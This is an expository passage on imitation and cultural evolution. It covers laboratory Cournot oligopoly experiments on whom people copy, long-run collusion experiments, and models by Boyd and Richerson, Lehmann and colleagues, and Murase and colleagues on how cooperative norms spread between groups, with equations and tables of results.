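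In ROLE, the only stochastically stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium. A player who leaves it earns less than their counterparts, so the change does not spread. Starting from 40 units each, the population can get there through single mistakes that each raise the player's profit. One X player cuts output to 20 and earns 400 while the other X players earn nothing, so they copy the cut. A Y player then cuts from 40 to 30 and earns 900 instead of 800, and the other Y players copy that. A Z player who cuts from 40 to 36 earns 1,224 instead of 1,200. After that, X players earn more at 30 than at 20, Z players earn more at 30 than at 36, and everyone ends up producing 30.

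The prediction for FULL is less clear because the same action can earn different amounts in the markets a player sees. Suppose everyone produces 40 and one player cuts to 30. A competitor in that player's market sees 30 units earning 300, and 40 units earning 400 in its own market and 0 in the other two. It stays at 40 if it judges each action by its highest payoff, but copies the cut if it judges by the average, which is only 200 for 40 units. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that 30, 36 and 40 are all stochastically stable when players judge by the highest payoff, and only 30 and 36 when they judge by the average.

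Profits should therefore be lowest in GROUP, highest in ROLE and in between in FULL. Sixty rounds is a short time for testing a long-run prediction, and real players make many mistakes, so Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated populations of nine players who imitated the best 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. Profits in the simulations followed the predicted order.

### What people produced

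Profits were similar everywhere in the first round, before anyone had seen any results, at 974 to 1,011 points, and then diverged. The outputs come from the 2003 version of Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler's *Imitation*, and all the measured and simulated figures are averages over the last 30 rounds.

| Treatment | Long-run prediction | Simulated profit | Measured profit | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
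| GROUP | 40 | 205 | 605 | 33.6 |
| FULL | 30 to 40 | 591 | 691 | 32.3 |
| ROLE | 30 | 855 | 805 | 30.7 |

The treatments rank in the order the theory predicts, and the differences between them are statistically significant. A rank test on population averages gives a p-value of 0.037 for the difference in profit between GROUP and FULL and 0.006 for the difference between FULL and ROLE. For output, the corresponding p-values are 0.02 and 0.008. Output rose over time in all three treatments, but the rise in ROLE was smaller and not significant.

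The differences are much smaller than in the simulation, however. Simulated players earned 650 points more in ROLE than in GROUP, and real players earned 200 more. People who watched their competitors overproduced, but on average they stayed closer to 30 units than to 40.

The average output in ROLE is consistent with the Nash prediction but cannot establish it, because random choice would give nearly the same average as Nash play. A person who picked one of the five actions at random in every round would produce 29.8 units on average, and a population of such people would earn about 855 points each. Individual behaviour in ROLE was also far from settled. Players changed their action in 65 per cent of rounds, against 52 per cent in GROUP and 80 per cent for someone choosing at random. The variance of a player's output over the last 30 rounds averaged 53 in ROLE and 43 in GROUP, compared with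 57 for random choice. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that watching competitors pushes output up, but weaker evidence that watching counterparts brings people to the equilibrium.

### Whether people copied

To see whether imitation caused the difference, Apesteguia and colleagues compared every choice with what the player had just seen.

| Player's next choice | GROUP | FULL | ROLE |
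|---|---|---|---|
| The best-earning action in view | 41% | 33% | 36% |
| A better action than their own, but not the best | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Their own action, though a better one was in view | 18% | 23% | 12% |
| A worse action than their own | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| An action nobody in view had used | 33% | 27% | 42% |

The top row includes players who already had the best action and kept it. Many choices were experiments with something new, which no imitation rule explains. But when players chose an action they had seen, it was rarely a worse one. Over all treatments, they switched to a worse action in 8.3 per cent of choices, compared with 16 per cent for simulated players who chose at random with the same overall frequencies of the five actions.

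Apesteguia and colleagues counted a choice as consistent with "imitate the best" if the player took the best action they had observed or stayed put. By this generous standard, 59 per cent of choices were consistent in GROUP, 55 per cent in FULL and 48 per cent in ROLE, compared with 35 per cent for the random players. Players differed widely. About a tenth followed the rule in more than 80 per cent of their choices, and some followed it no more often than a random player would.

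Copying also rose with the payoff gap, as it does under both the Fermi rule and Schlag's rule. Among players who changed their action, every extra 100 points between their own earnings and the best earnings they could see raised the chance that they moved to the best action by 5.5 percentage points in GROUP, 2.5 in ROLE and 1.6 in FULL. The player's own earnings hardly mattered once the regressions accounted for the gap.

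Whether players changed at all followed a different pattern. They changed more often when the gap was large, but also when their own earnings were low, whatever the gap. The Fermi rule cannot account for this second effect, because it depends only on the gap. The gap is also a weak predictor of what any one person will do. The regression on where players moved explained 8 per cent of the variation in GROUP and about 1 per cent in FULL.

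Players might also have been repeating whatever had paid them well before, without looking at anyone else. Apesteguia and colleagues added a measure of this to the regressions. It helped predict whether players changed their action, but the effect of the payoff gap stayed about the same size.

Afterwards the players explained how they had decided. In GROUP, 39 of the 54 said that the payoffs of the others in their group had mattered to them. In ROLE, 33 said the same about their counterparts' payoffs. Seventeen people in ROLE described their choices as random, compared with nine in GROUP. Eight players in GROUP had roughly worked out the payoff structure, but this helped them little. One of them wrote, "I attempted to reach AAA but my co-players liked to play E".

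The stronger copying in GROUP surprised Apesteguia and colleagues, because counterparts were certain to face the same problem as the observer, while a competitor might, for all the players knew, have had a different payoff rule. They suggested that copying a more successful player appeals more when that player is a direct competitor. Alternatively, GROUP players may have received a clearer signal. Within a market, a higher output always earned more unless the price was zero, so GROUP players repeatedly saw larger producers earn more. A counterpart's earnings depended on two opponents whom the observer had not faced. For example, an output of 36 earned 1,584 against two players who produced 20 each, but 144 against two who produced 40 each. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

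### Does whom matter more than how?

The 2005 paper's abstract concludes that "it is more important whom one imitates rather than how". The 2003 wording was stronger, attributing the different predictions "exclusively" to what players could observe. The abstract of *Imitation*, published by Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007, attributed them mainly to information and "to a lesser extent" to behavioural rules.

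The later wording is better because the proofs cover only rules under which nobody ever moves to a worse action. Schlag also proposed a rule for people who see two others, and people following it sometimes move to a worse action. Apesteguia and colleagues show that with this rule every action can become the norm in the long run, in all three treatments. The Fermi rule has the same effect because it also allows moves to worse actions. Under such rules, whom people watch can still change how much time the population spends at each output, but it no longer determines which outputs are possible.

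Memory also affects long-run output. In Alós-Ferrer (2001), *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, firms imitate success as in Vega-Redondo's model but remember at least one earlier round. Their long-run outputs cover the whole range between the Nash and Walrasian levels. Judging by the payoff table, this may be because a firm that remembers earning 900 at 30 units has a reason to return to that output after seeing a competitor earn 800 at 40.

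The experiment varied only whom people could watch, and this made a difference. It had no treatment in which people watched the same others but imitated them in a different way, so it cannot show whether whom people watch matters more than how they imitate.

### A small advantage for one firm

The theory behind GROUP assumes that all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that if firms can adjust output in small enough steps, the Walrasian prediction fails when one firm has even a slightly lower fixed cost. Every output level that all firms could share is then stochastically stable.

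The experiment gave one of three firms a bonus of 50 points per round, and outputs could mostly change in steps of half a unit. Suppose all three firms produce 30 units and the favoured firm cuts its output to 29.5. The price rises to 30.5, so the favoured firm earns about 900 from sales, or 950 with the bonus, while the others earn 915. The others see that it earned more, attribute this to its lower output, and copy it. Without the bonus, the firm that cut its output would have earned less than the others, and they would not have copied it. With the bonus, output can drift down as well as up. In simulations, this raised profits by more than 35 per cent, not counting the bonus itself.

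Real players showed no such effect. The 45 students played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds and saw their competitors' outputs and earnings. Average output was 34.1 units when the firms were identical and 34.7 when one had the bonus. In both cases, the most common choice was 40 units and profits were about 40 per cent below the Nash level. With only seven groups in one condition and eight in the other, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the simulated effect was large, and the small difference in the students' output was in the opposite direction.

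This complicates "imitate the best" as an explanation of high output. Apesteguia and colleagues point out that players who want to earn more than their competitors would choose 40 units with or without the bonus, since the bonus adds the same amount whatever they produce. Such rivalry could also have contributed to the high output in GROUP, because wanting to get ahead and copying the top earner both tend to raise output. Apesteguia and colleagues left open which of the two explains their results.

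### What happens over 1,200 rounds

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment of 1,200 rounds, where sixty had seemed long enough for behaviour to settle. The 72 students had four seconds per round and played in markets of two or three firms that stayed together for 400 rounds at a time. As in GROUP, players saw what their competitors produced and earned but did not know the payoff rule. The market had a different demand curve, so the outputs are on a different scale.

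| Firms in the market | Cooperative output | Nash output | Walrasian output | Median, rounds 1–50 | Median, rounds 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.08 |

Output began above the Nash level, as in the shorter experiments, but then fell below it. By the final 400 rounds, the median profit in two-firm markets was 68.5 points out of a possible 69. Three-firm markets were less cooperative, but their median profit also rose above the Nash level.

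Friedman and colleagues found that players changed how they imitated. In the first 50 rounds, players moved towards the highest output among the firms in their market. In the last 50, they moved towards their competitors' average output, regardless of how profitable it was. This matching makes cooperation profitable. When a firm cuts its output, the others soon cut theirs too and the price rises, while a firm that raises its output gains only until the others catch up. Players also tended to keep moving in a direction that had just raised their profit and to turn back when profit fell, which led firms with matched outputs to cut production further together.

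Players did not need to understand the game for this to work. Some of them took a paid quiz afterwards, which included a question about what a firm should do if its competitors produced the Nash output. All 24 wrongly answered that it would earn more by producing above the Nash level.

These players watched their own competitors throughout, yet their markets went from near the least profitable outcome to well below the Nash output, and markets of two players came close to full cooperation. The change in how people imitated made more difference here than the change in whom they watched had made in Bonn. The Bonn players could hardly have learned to cooperate this way, because they met new competitors in each round, and matching disciplines a rival only if the two meet again.

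Cooperation is harder to sustain with more firms. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the 1,200-round experiment with the linear demand curve of the earlier studies and with fixed groups. Three of their six two-firm markets held on to the cooperative output, and the other three settled near the Nash level. None of the six four-firm markets stayed cooperative. One approached the cooperative output around round 800, but its output then rose again. Over the last 400 rounds, the four-firm markets averaged 22.2 units per firm, about halfway between the Nash output of 19.8 and the Walrasian output of 24.75.

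## Norms that spread by copying neighbouring groups

Groups in the Bonn experiment broke up after every round, so no group could develop a norm that outsiders might copy. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, modelled lasting groups whose members mostly learn from each other but occasionally compare payoffs with someone in a neighbouring group. Under plausible conditions, a norm that benefits the group then spreads from one group to the next. This result requires a game in which either of two norms can sustain itself, unlike the donation game.

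### Two norms that sustain themselves

*Boyd and Richerson's group selection* (Collins, 2012) describes Boyd and Richerson's example about drinking. Some people drink more than is good for them in the long run. Puritans disapprove, which makes drinking less attractive, so a group of puritans drinks less and does better than a group of tolerant people. But puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, and a group tends to end up with one norm or the other.

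Let x be the share of a group that follows the better norm. The payoffs are

payoff under the other norm = 1 + g·x

payoff under the better norm = 1 + g·x + s(x − x̃)

Everyone in the group receives the benefit g·x, whichever norm they follow. Only followers of the better norm receive s(x − x̃), which is positive only when their share x is above x̃. As with the stag hunters, in-group imitation spreads the better norm when its share is above x̃ and removes it when its share is below. Unlike the donation game, this game therefore has an unstable equilibrium, x̃, between two stable ones.

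The Cultural Evolution Society's course script *Coordination and norms* derives the threshold x̃ from the payoffs of individual meetings. If two followers of the better norm each gain δ from matching, and a follower who meets a non-follower loses h, then x̃ = h/(δ + h). With δ = 1 and h = 0.5, the norm needs a third of the group. The benefit g does not appear in this formula, so even a norm with a very large benefit could disappear from a group in which 30 per cent of people follow it.

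### Where the change comes from

People copy a role model with probability ½[1 + β(role model's payoff − own payoff)]. Unlike the Fermi rule, this probability is linear in the payoff difference, but for small differences it matches the Fermi rule with 2β in place of β.

Suppose that in each round everyone in a large group makes one comparison, in-group with probability μ_in and otherwise, with probability μ_out, with a member of a neighbouring group where the better norm has share y. The payoffs and the copying rule then give the change in x as the sum of three parts:

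in-group comparison: μ_in · βs · x(1 − x)(x − x̃)

out-group mixing: μ_out · ½(y − x)

out-group payoff advantage: μ_out · ½β · [g(y − x)² + s(1 − x)y(y − x̃) + s·x(1 − y)(x − x̃)]

The in-group part moves x further from x̃, whether x is above or below it. Mixing would occur even if people ignored payoffs, and it moves the two groups towards each other by equal amounts. The group benefit g matters only in the last part, where it multiplies the square of the difference between the groups. It therefore raises the better norm's share in both groups, and its effect is largest when everyone in one group follows the norm and no one in the other does.

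When β = 0.5, s = 1, g = 1 and x̃ = 0.4, people earn 2.6 in a group where everyone follows the better norm and 1 in a neighbouring group where nobody does. Someone in the second group who observes a member of the first copies that person's norm with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 in the other direction.

However, a new convert surrounded by followers of the other norm earns 0.6 while the neighbours earn 1, so in-group comparison tends to undo the conversion. This effect is strongest when about a fifth of the group has converted, and it then reduces the converted share by about 1.6 percentage points per round. Out-group comparison adds about 0.68 × μ_out to the share at that point, where μ_out is the fraction of comparisons made with the other group. The norm therefore keeps spreading if a little over 2 per cent of comparisons are with the other group. Once more than 40 per cent of the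 group has converted, in-group comparison favours the norm, and the norm can spread from the converted group to the next one.

The equations give these outcomes for other settings, all with β = 0.5 and s = 1:

| Groups | x̃ | g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.4 | 1 | Better norm takes both if μ_out exceeds about 2.3% |
| Two | 0.6 | 1 | Better norm takes both if μ_out exceeds about 6.5% |
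| Two | 0.6 | 0 | Other norm takes both if μ_out exceeds about 4.7% |
| Chain, one starts with the better norm | 0.4 | 1 | Better norm spreads along the chain if μ_out exceeds about 5.5% |
| Chain, one starts with the better norm | 0.6 | 1 | Better norm never converts a neighbour |

The higher the unstable point x̃, the harder it is for the better norm to spread. Removing the group benefit can reverse the direction of spread, because the first group then loses the better norm before the second can adopt it. The norm spreads less easily along a chain of groups than between two groups, because a group in the chain makes only half of its outside comparisons with the side that already has the norm. When x̃ = 0.6, a single group with the norm cannot spread it along a chain, because it either has too little contact for its neighbours to adopt the norm or so much that it loses the norm itself.

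The Cultural Evolution Society's script simulates two groups with x̃ at one third. The better norm started at 60 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in the other. It did not spread to the second group when 1 per cent of observations were of the other group, but it did at 2 per cent. In very large groups, the threshold for those payoffs would be about 2.4 per cent, so random fluctuations probably helped the norm spread at 2 per cent.

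The spread of a better norm also depends on people looking at neighbouring groups rather than at groups in general. *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) considers a population where outside role models come from any group at random. If one group out of 500 has the better norm, only one in 499 of the outsiders that people elsewhere see comes from that group. When in-group copying is strong, the norm then survives in the group where it began but does not spread.

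### Speed, compared with the extinction of groups

In the two-group example with x̃ = 0.4 and μ_out = 10 per cent, the second group passes the unstable point after eight rounds and reaches 90 per cent after nineteen. In a chain, each further group takes about 40 rounds.

The older explanation for group-beneficial norms is that groups without them die out. Boyd and colleagues simulated this with 50 groups of 1,000 people, one of which began with the norm. Each year a group without the norm had a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction, a rate they chose to fit records of tribal societies, and people from one surviving group resettled the empty place. The norm spread over a 500-year run. The extinction rate implies about this pace, because a group without the norm lasts 67 years on average and early on its replacement nearly always lacks the norm too. Half the groups should have the norm after about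 260 years and all but one after about 520.

Whether copying spreads a norm faster than group extinction does depends on how often people compare payoffs. At one comparison per person per year, copying along a chain of groups brings the norm to more groups for the first century and a half. After that, extinction brings it to more, because copying along a chain adds groups only at the two ends, while every group with the norm can resettle empty places anywhere. At one comparison a month, the norm crosses a boundary every three or four years and covers a chain of 50 groups in less than a century. Copying also works when no group is at risk of dying out.

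### Combining norms from different groups

Boyd and Richerson also showed that copying allows norms that began in different groups to combine. Suppose one group has a norm against drunkenness and a distant one has a norm of helping the sick. As each norm spreads, some groups come to have both. This happens less readily when norms spread through group extinction, because the settlers who replace an extinct group bring their whole culture with them, and one useful norm can replace another.

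Where two equally valuable norms meet, people on either side of the boundary earn the same, so nobody has a payoff reason to copy the other side. If people copy one norm at a time, only mixing then carries each norm across the boundary, and by the equation above it does so when the unstable points lie below about one half. Once a group has both norms, it earns more than its neighbours, and the combination can spread like a single norm.

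### Choosing among stable norms

In a donation game, a fixed cost replaces s(x − x̃). The in-group part of the equation is then negative at every x, so no group keeps the norm long enough for anyone to copy it. Boyd and colleagues also state that altruistic behaviour cannot spread in this model because no group favours it. Something else, such as punishment, reputation, repeated dealings or conformist copying, must first make cooperation beneficial or help it persist once it is common. The model then shows which of several self-sustaining norms a population of groups ends up with, a process that *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* calls equilibrium selection.

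The usual objection to group selection is that selfish individuals invade cooperative groups. Boyd and Richerson (2010) argue in *Transmission coupling mechanisms* that this objection doesn't apply to selection among stable equilibria. For example, a lone tolerant person among puritans is worse off, and so attracts few imitators.

Collins doubts that this is group selection, because the norm spreads inside a newly converted group only if individuals gain by it. That is true above the unstable point. But the two-group results with x̃ = 0.6 show that g, which gives no one an advantage over other members of their own group, can determine which norm wins. The difference between groups can determine whether a group begins to convert, and individual advantage then completes the conversion.

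The model also assumes that people can see both a group's norm and its payoff, and that they copy the norm that produced the payoff. As an example of copying the wrong thing, the Cultural Evolution Society's script mentions the cargo cults of the Pacific, whose members built wooden control towers and drilled like American soldiers in the hope of similar wealth. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* notes that fishing gangs might copy a neighbour's radio antennas but not an effective bookkeeping system. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* (2017) says that copying between groups may explain the spread of early Christian norms of mutual aid. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* raises the possibility that people also design and change their norms out of self-interest. A group that can agree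 to switch does not need to wait for enough members to copy outsiders one by one.

### Does culture favour helping more than genes do?

Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, challenged the general idea that cultural transmission makes helping easier to evolve. In their model, helping has a cost C to the helper and gives a total benefit B to the rest of the group, whatever the others do. They compared children who inherit their parents' behaviour and move to another group with probability m, and adults who imitate someone from another group with probability m.

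Helping group mates succeed also makes them stronger competitors. Under inheritance, they have more children, who compete with the helper's children for places in the group. This happens only when both sets of children stay, which has probability (1 − m)². Under imitation, group mates compete as models for others to copy. When an outsider copies one of them, nobody leaves the group, so the copied behaviour remains there and continues to compete. Lehmann and colleagues show that the corresponding factor is then (1 − m), which is larger.

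In groups of ten with m = 0.1, their formulas give these effects on the spread of helping when payoffs have only a weak influence:

| | Inheritance | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping | −C | −C |
| Help received from other helpers | +0.299B | +0.299B |
| Extra competition | −0.299(B − C) | −0.332(B − C) |
| Total | −0.70C | −0.67C − 0.033B |

Under inheritance the benefit cancels out exactly, so helping that lowers the helper's own payoff fails however useful it is to others. Under imitation, a larger benefit makes such helping even less likely to spread. Selection can even favour harm. A behaviour that lowers its user's payoff by 1 spreads if it lowers the total payoff of the rest of the group by more than about 20. The Bonn markets created a similar incentive, since a player who raised output from 30 to 40 lost money but made competitors lose more.

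Lehmann and colleagues found that culture works against helping when everyone updates at once, though this effect shrinks as groups grow. If one person updates at a time, the benefit of helping cancels out. Helping can evolve in groups of any size if it affects only how many children people have, and children or adults often copy a group leader. With m = 0.1 and half of all people copying the leader, the benefit must be about 17 times the cost for helping to evolve.

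Boyd and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every form of cultural transmission helps cooperation, and that Lehmann and colleagues had modelled a different behaviour. Lehmann and colleagues agree that the behaviours differ, and attribute the different conclusions to the norm in the 2002 model, which benefits its followers once it is common enough. Their objection holds for unconditional helping but does not refute the 2002 result.

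Lehmann and colleagues put the 2002 norm into finite groups and found that genetic inheritance would favour it more strongly than imitation would at the same rate of mixing, because local competition would be weaker with genetic inheritance. This undercuts the broader claim that culture as such promotes cooperation.

The remaining disagreement is about how strongly payoffs influence copying. Lehmann and colleagues assume the influence is slight, so mixing between groups happens faster than adaptation within them. Boyd and colleagues think the reverse is true of culture. They simulated 500 groups of 100 people, in which 2 per cent of role models came from outside the group. Half the groups started with one stable norm and half with another. When payoffs influenced copying weakly (β = 0.01), the share of variation that lay between groups fell to about 0.2. When the influence was stronger (β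 = 0.5), the share stayed at about 0.8, and larger groups did not reduce it. Genes rarely respond to selection this fast compared with migration, so Boyd and colleagues expect stable differences between large groups to be cultural.

Lehmann and colleagues also pointed out that Boyd and Richerson had assumed that one group already had the better norm. In finite groups, chance can provide this starting point. Where the norm brings no benefit to the group as a whole, the condition they derived for a rare norm to spread is

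x̃ < 1 / [N·m(2 − m) − (1 − m)]

With m = 0.02, the unstable point must be below about 0.34 in groups of 100 and below 0.026 in groups of 1,000, so chance helps little in large groups. Boyd and colleagues suggest two routes that do not depend on group size. People may copy a norm along with something else they want to imitate. For example, if a lake village's food supply shifts to fish, people may imitate its fishermen, who happen to be cooperative. Or a shared event may change many minds at once, as defeat in the Second World War seems to have done in Japan. Both routes are plausible, but Boyd and colleagues do not estimate how often they occur.

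There is better evidence for the strength of cultural forces. Boyd and colleagues cite work by Bell, Richerson and McElreath, who found that differences between neighbouring nations accounted for a share of total cultural variation at least ten times as large as their share of total genetic variation. Copying a few leaders is unlikely to explain this. In a Fijian village of 210 people, the chance that two villagers had learned about fishing, yams or medicinal plants from the same person was only about 3 to 5 per cent.

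The same evidence raises a difficulty for spread by copying. Boyd and colleagues point to the boundary between Romance and Germanic languages, which also separates different economic norms and has stayed roughly in place for two thousand years despite large movements of people. Strong in-group copying can keep such a boundary in place, but in the equation above it also raises the amount of outside contact that a better norm needs in order to cross it.

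## Cooperators in many small groups

Boyd and Richerson's norms could sustain themselves once enough of a group followed them, but cooperation in the donation game cannot, because a defector always earns more than the cooperators in the same group. A small group can still become all cooperators by chance, and it stays that way until a defector appears. Meanwhile, its members earn more than people in groups of defectors, and some outsiders may copy them. Murase and colleagues worked out when this gives cooperation the advantage over defection.

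The population has M groups of N people, who play only within their own group. The design comes from a model by Hauert and Imhof (2012), in which strategies moved between groups by migration instead of copying. Out-group comparisons are so rare that each group settles on one strategy before the next such comparison, and mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over every group before the next mutation. Modellers call this a separation of time scales.

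### From one cooperator to the whole population

A new cooperator must first take over their own group. Let ρ_C be the chance that a lone cooperator takes over a group of defectors, and ρ_D the chance that a lone defector takes over a group of cooperators. The formula for a single population applies, with β_in as the intensity of selection, and gives

ρ_D / ρ_C = exp(β_in·[b + (N − 1)c])

Now suppose that k of the M groups cooperate. An out-group comparison has a defector as the observer and a cooperator as the role model with probability k(M − k)/[M(M − 1)], and the reverse pairing is equally likely. The cooperator earns b − c and the defector earns nothing, so the defector copies with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β_out(b − c)]). The new cooperator is then alone among N − 1 defectors and takes over the group with probability ρ_C. The chance that the next out-group comparison converts a group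 to cooperation is the product of these three probabilities. The chance that it converts a group to defection has the same first factor, a copying probability of 1/(1 + exp[β_out(b − c)]) and ρ_D as the last factor. Dividing the chance of losing a cooperating group by the chance of gaining one gives

η = exp(β_in·[b + (N − 1)c] − β_out·(b − c))

The number k has dropped out, so this ratio stays the same throughout the process. The groups therefore behave like the people in a single population, and the argument that gave the fixation probability there works again. Starting with one cooperator among MN − 1 defectors, the chance that everyone ends up cooperating is

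Ψ_C = ρ_C / (1 + η + η² + … + η^(M−1))

The corresponding chance for a lone defector, Ψ_D, has ρ_D in place of ρ_C and 1/η in place of η. Murase and colleagues count selection as favouring cooperation if Ψ_C is larger than Ψ_D. The two formulas give

Ψ_C / Ψ_D = exp((M − 1)·β_out·(b − c) − M·β_in·[b + (N − 1)c])

A takeover of the whole population requires M takeovers inside groups but only M − 1 out-group comparisons that succeed, because the original mutant starts the first group. Selection therefore favours cooperation only if

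β_out · (M − 1)/M · (b − c) > β_in · [b + (N − 1)c]

The left side contains one comparison, in which cooperators earn b − c more than defectors. The right side contains the N − 1 steps by which a strategy spreads through a group, and in each step defectors earn c + b/(N − 1) more than cooperators.

### How much more outsiders' payoffs must matter

With many groups, the condition sets a minimum of 1 + Nc/(b − c) for β_out/β_in. The table gives this minimum for c = 1.

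| People per group | b = 3, many groups | b = 3, two groups | b = 30, many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 51 | 102 | 4.45 |

Cooperation does best in small groups, and a larger benefit b helps it, whereas in a single population a larger b only widens the defectors' lead. But the minimum is always above 1, so if people respond equally strongly to payoffs inside and outside their group, selection never favours cooperation, whatever the benefit or the size of the groups.

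When the intensities are equal, dividing people into groups does not change the ratio of the two takeover chances. The exponent above becomes −β[b + (MN − 1)c], the same as for a single population of MN people. At β = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over ten groups of ten with probability 0.0000040 and a single group of 100 with probability 0.0000036.

Raising β_out alone makes a large difference. The next table is for ten groups of ten with b = 3, c = 1 and β_in = 0.1. Under neutral drift, a lone newcomer would take over with probability 0.01.

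| β_out | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000007 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000040 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.036 |
| 0.67 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.048 | practically 0 |

At β_out = 0.67, a lone cooperator and a lone defector have equal chances of taking over, both below 0.01, because each strategy does badly as a newcomer. A lone cooperator does better than drift only when β_out exceeds about 0.69. Its chance cannot rise above ρ_C, here 0.051, however large β_out becomes, because a cooperating group must arise by chance before anyone can copy it.

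A favourable ratio of intensities may therefore have little practical effect. If β_in is 1 and β_out is 10, the ratio is the same as when they are 0.1 and 1, and selection again favours cooperation. But ρ_C is now 0.0000045, so about 220,000 cooperators would have to appear before one of them took over the first group.

The later stages are slow too. Murase and colleagues note that defectors may repeatedly copy members of cooperating groups, then return to defection by copying the other defectors in their own group. Their formula for the duration of a successful takeover, from the first cooperating group to the last, gives about 1,500 out-group comparisons when the intensities are 0.1 and 1, and about 11 million, or more than 100,000 for each person, when they are 1 and 10.

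It is also doubtful that people respond more strongly to outsiders' payoffs. In the Bonn market experiment, payoff differences influenced copying about twice as strongly when players watched their competitors as when they watched counterparts in other groups. That was a different game, and the cause is unclear, but a difference in this direction works against cooperation. People can usually judge others' earnings more easily inside their own group than outside it.

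### Other games

The same steps work for any game with two strategies, A and B. Write AB for what an A player earns against a B player, and similarly for the other pairings. Selection favours A if

β_in·[(N/2)(AB − BA) + (N/2 − 1)(AA − BB)] + β_out·((M − 1)/M)·(AA − BB) > 0

If the out-group term dominates, the strategy that earns more against itself wins. If there is only one group of two, the condition reduces to AB > BA, so the strategy that earns more than its partner wins, even if both earn little.

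Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, give a general rule of this form. For almost any population structure under weak selection, A has the advantage if σ·AA + AB > BA + σ·BB, where the number σ describes the structure and equals 1 in a large well-mixed population. Rearranging the condition of Murase and colleagues gives

σ = 1 − 2/N + (2/N)·(β_out/β_in)·(M − 1)/M

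and for the Fermi rule this holds at any intensity of selection. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 needs a σ above 2.

In the stag hunt, the required σ is lower. If hares are worth 3 instead of 1, selection in one large population favours hunting hares. Selection favours stag hunting only when σ is above 1.5. With many groups of ten, this happens when β_out is more than 3.5 times β_in, and with groups of two, when it is more than 1.5 times β_in.

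### Why the rate of out-group copying cancels

These conditions do not depend on the rate μ_out. Doubling it doubles both the chance that a defector looks at a cooperating group and the chance that a cooperator looks at a defecting group, so the population changes twice as fast but the relative odds of moving in each direction stay the same. In Boyd and Richerson's model, by contrast, a norm spread only if μ_out exceeded a threshold, because new converts had to arrive faster than in-group comparison could win them back. Here each convert succeeds or fails before the next arrives.

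With groups of ten, the cancellation works only while out-group comparisons make up much less than one in 162 updates. Nobody in this model can draw themselves as the role model, so under drift a newcomer who takes over such a group needs 162 updates in that group on average.

Mutations must also be much rarer than out-group comparisons. Murase and colleagues analysed the case of very many groups in which mutations and out-group comparisons are about equally common, though both are rare compared with in-group comparisons. If a mutant picks one of the two strategies at random, their equation with b = 3, c = 1, groups of ten, β_in = 0.1 and β_out = 1 gives the following long-run shares of cooperating groups.

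| Mutations as a share of mutations and out-group comparisons | Groups that cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 23% |

Mutation works against cooperation because a lone defector takes over a group more easily than a lone cooperator does. More frequent out-group comparison can therefore help cooperation spread faster than mutation destroys it.

If people copy outsiders without regard to payoffs, selection does not favour cooperation at any rate of copying outsiders. Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, made the same two-level calculation for microbes that migrate between groups at rates that do not depend on how well a group is doing. Their result corresponds to β_out = 0, and selection never favours cooperation. Migration rates cancel here as well.

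The layout of the groups made little difference either. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over was the same in a ring, a grid or a network that connected every group to every other, and slightly below neutral drift under weak selection. The chance was higher in a star-shaped network if the central group sent more migrants to each outer group than it received from that group, but it was still below the neutral value.

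This result differs from other work on networks, in which cooperation can spread if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. In those models, each position holds one individual, who plays with neighbours and also competes with them to fill vacant positions. Moawad and colleagues attribute the difference to the link between the game and the spread of strategies. When only group members play together and migrants leave at the same rate whatever their group earns, the benefits of cooperation cannot help it spread to other groups. Payoff comparison between groups restores that link.

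These calculations assume that all groups have the same size. *Mutant Fixation for a Stochastic Evolutionary Model in Fragmented Populations* (Fu and Komarova, 2026) develops a framework for groups of different sizes joined by rare migration, which would suit real communities better.

### Adding conformist copying

People adopt behaviour because it is common as well as because it is successful. Many researchers expected this conformism to help cooperation by keeping groups different from each other. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) tested the idea in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* by adding conformist copying to the two-level model.

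In their model, a share γ of in-group comparisons ignore payoffs. In these, the probability that the observer copies the role model rises with the difference between the share of the group that behaves like the role model and the share that behaves like the observer. The parameter β_C sets how strongly this difference matters, just as β does for payoffs, and at β_C = 0 the observer copies at random. Comparisons between groups are rare and depend only on payoffs.

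Molleman and colleagues divided 1,000 people into between 10 and 200 groups, started with a single cooperator and calculated the chance that everyone ended up cooperating. That chance rose as conformist copying became more common, but this doesn't show that conformity helps, because more conformist copying also means less payoff-based copying, which drives cooperators out of their groups. They therefore ran the same calculation with random copying in place of conformist copying. Cooperation did better with random copying over the whole range of group sizes and values of γ.

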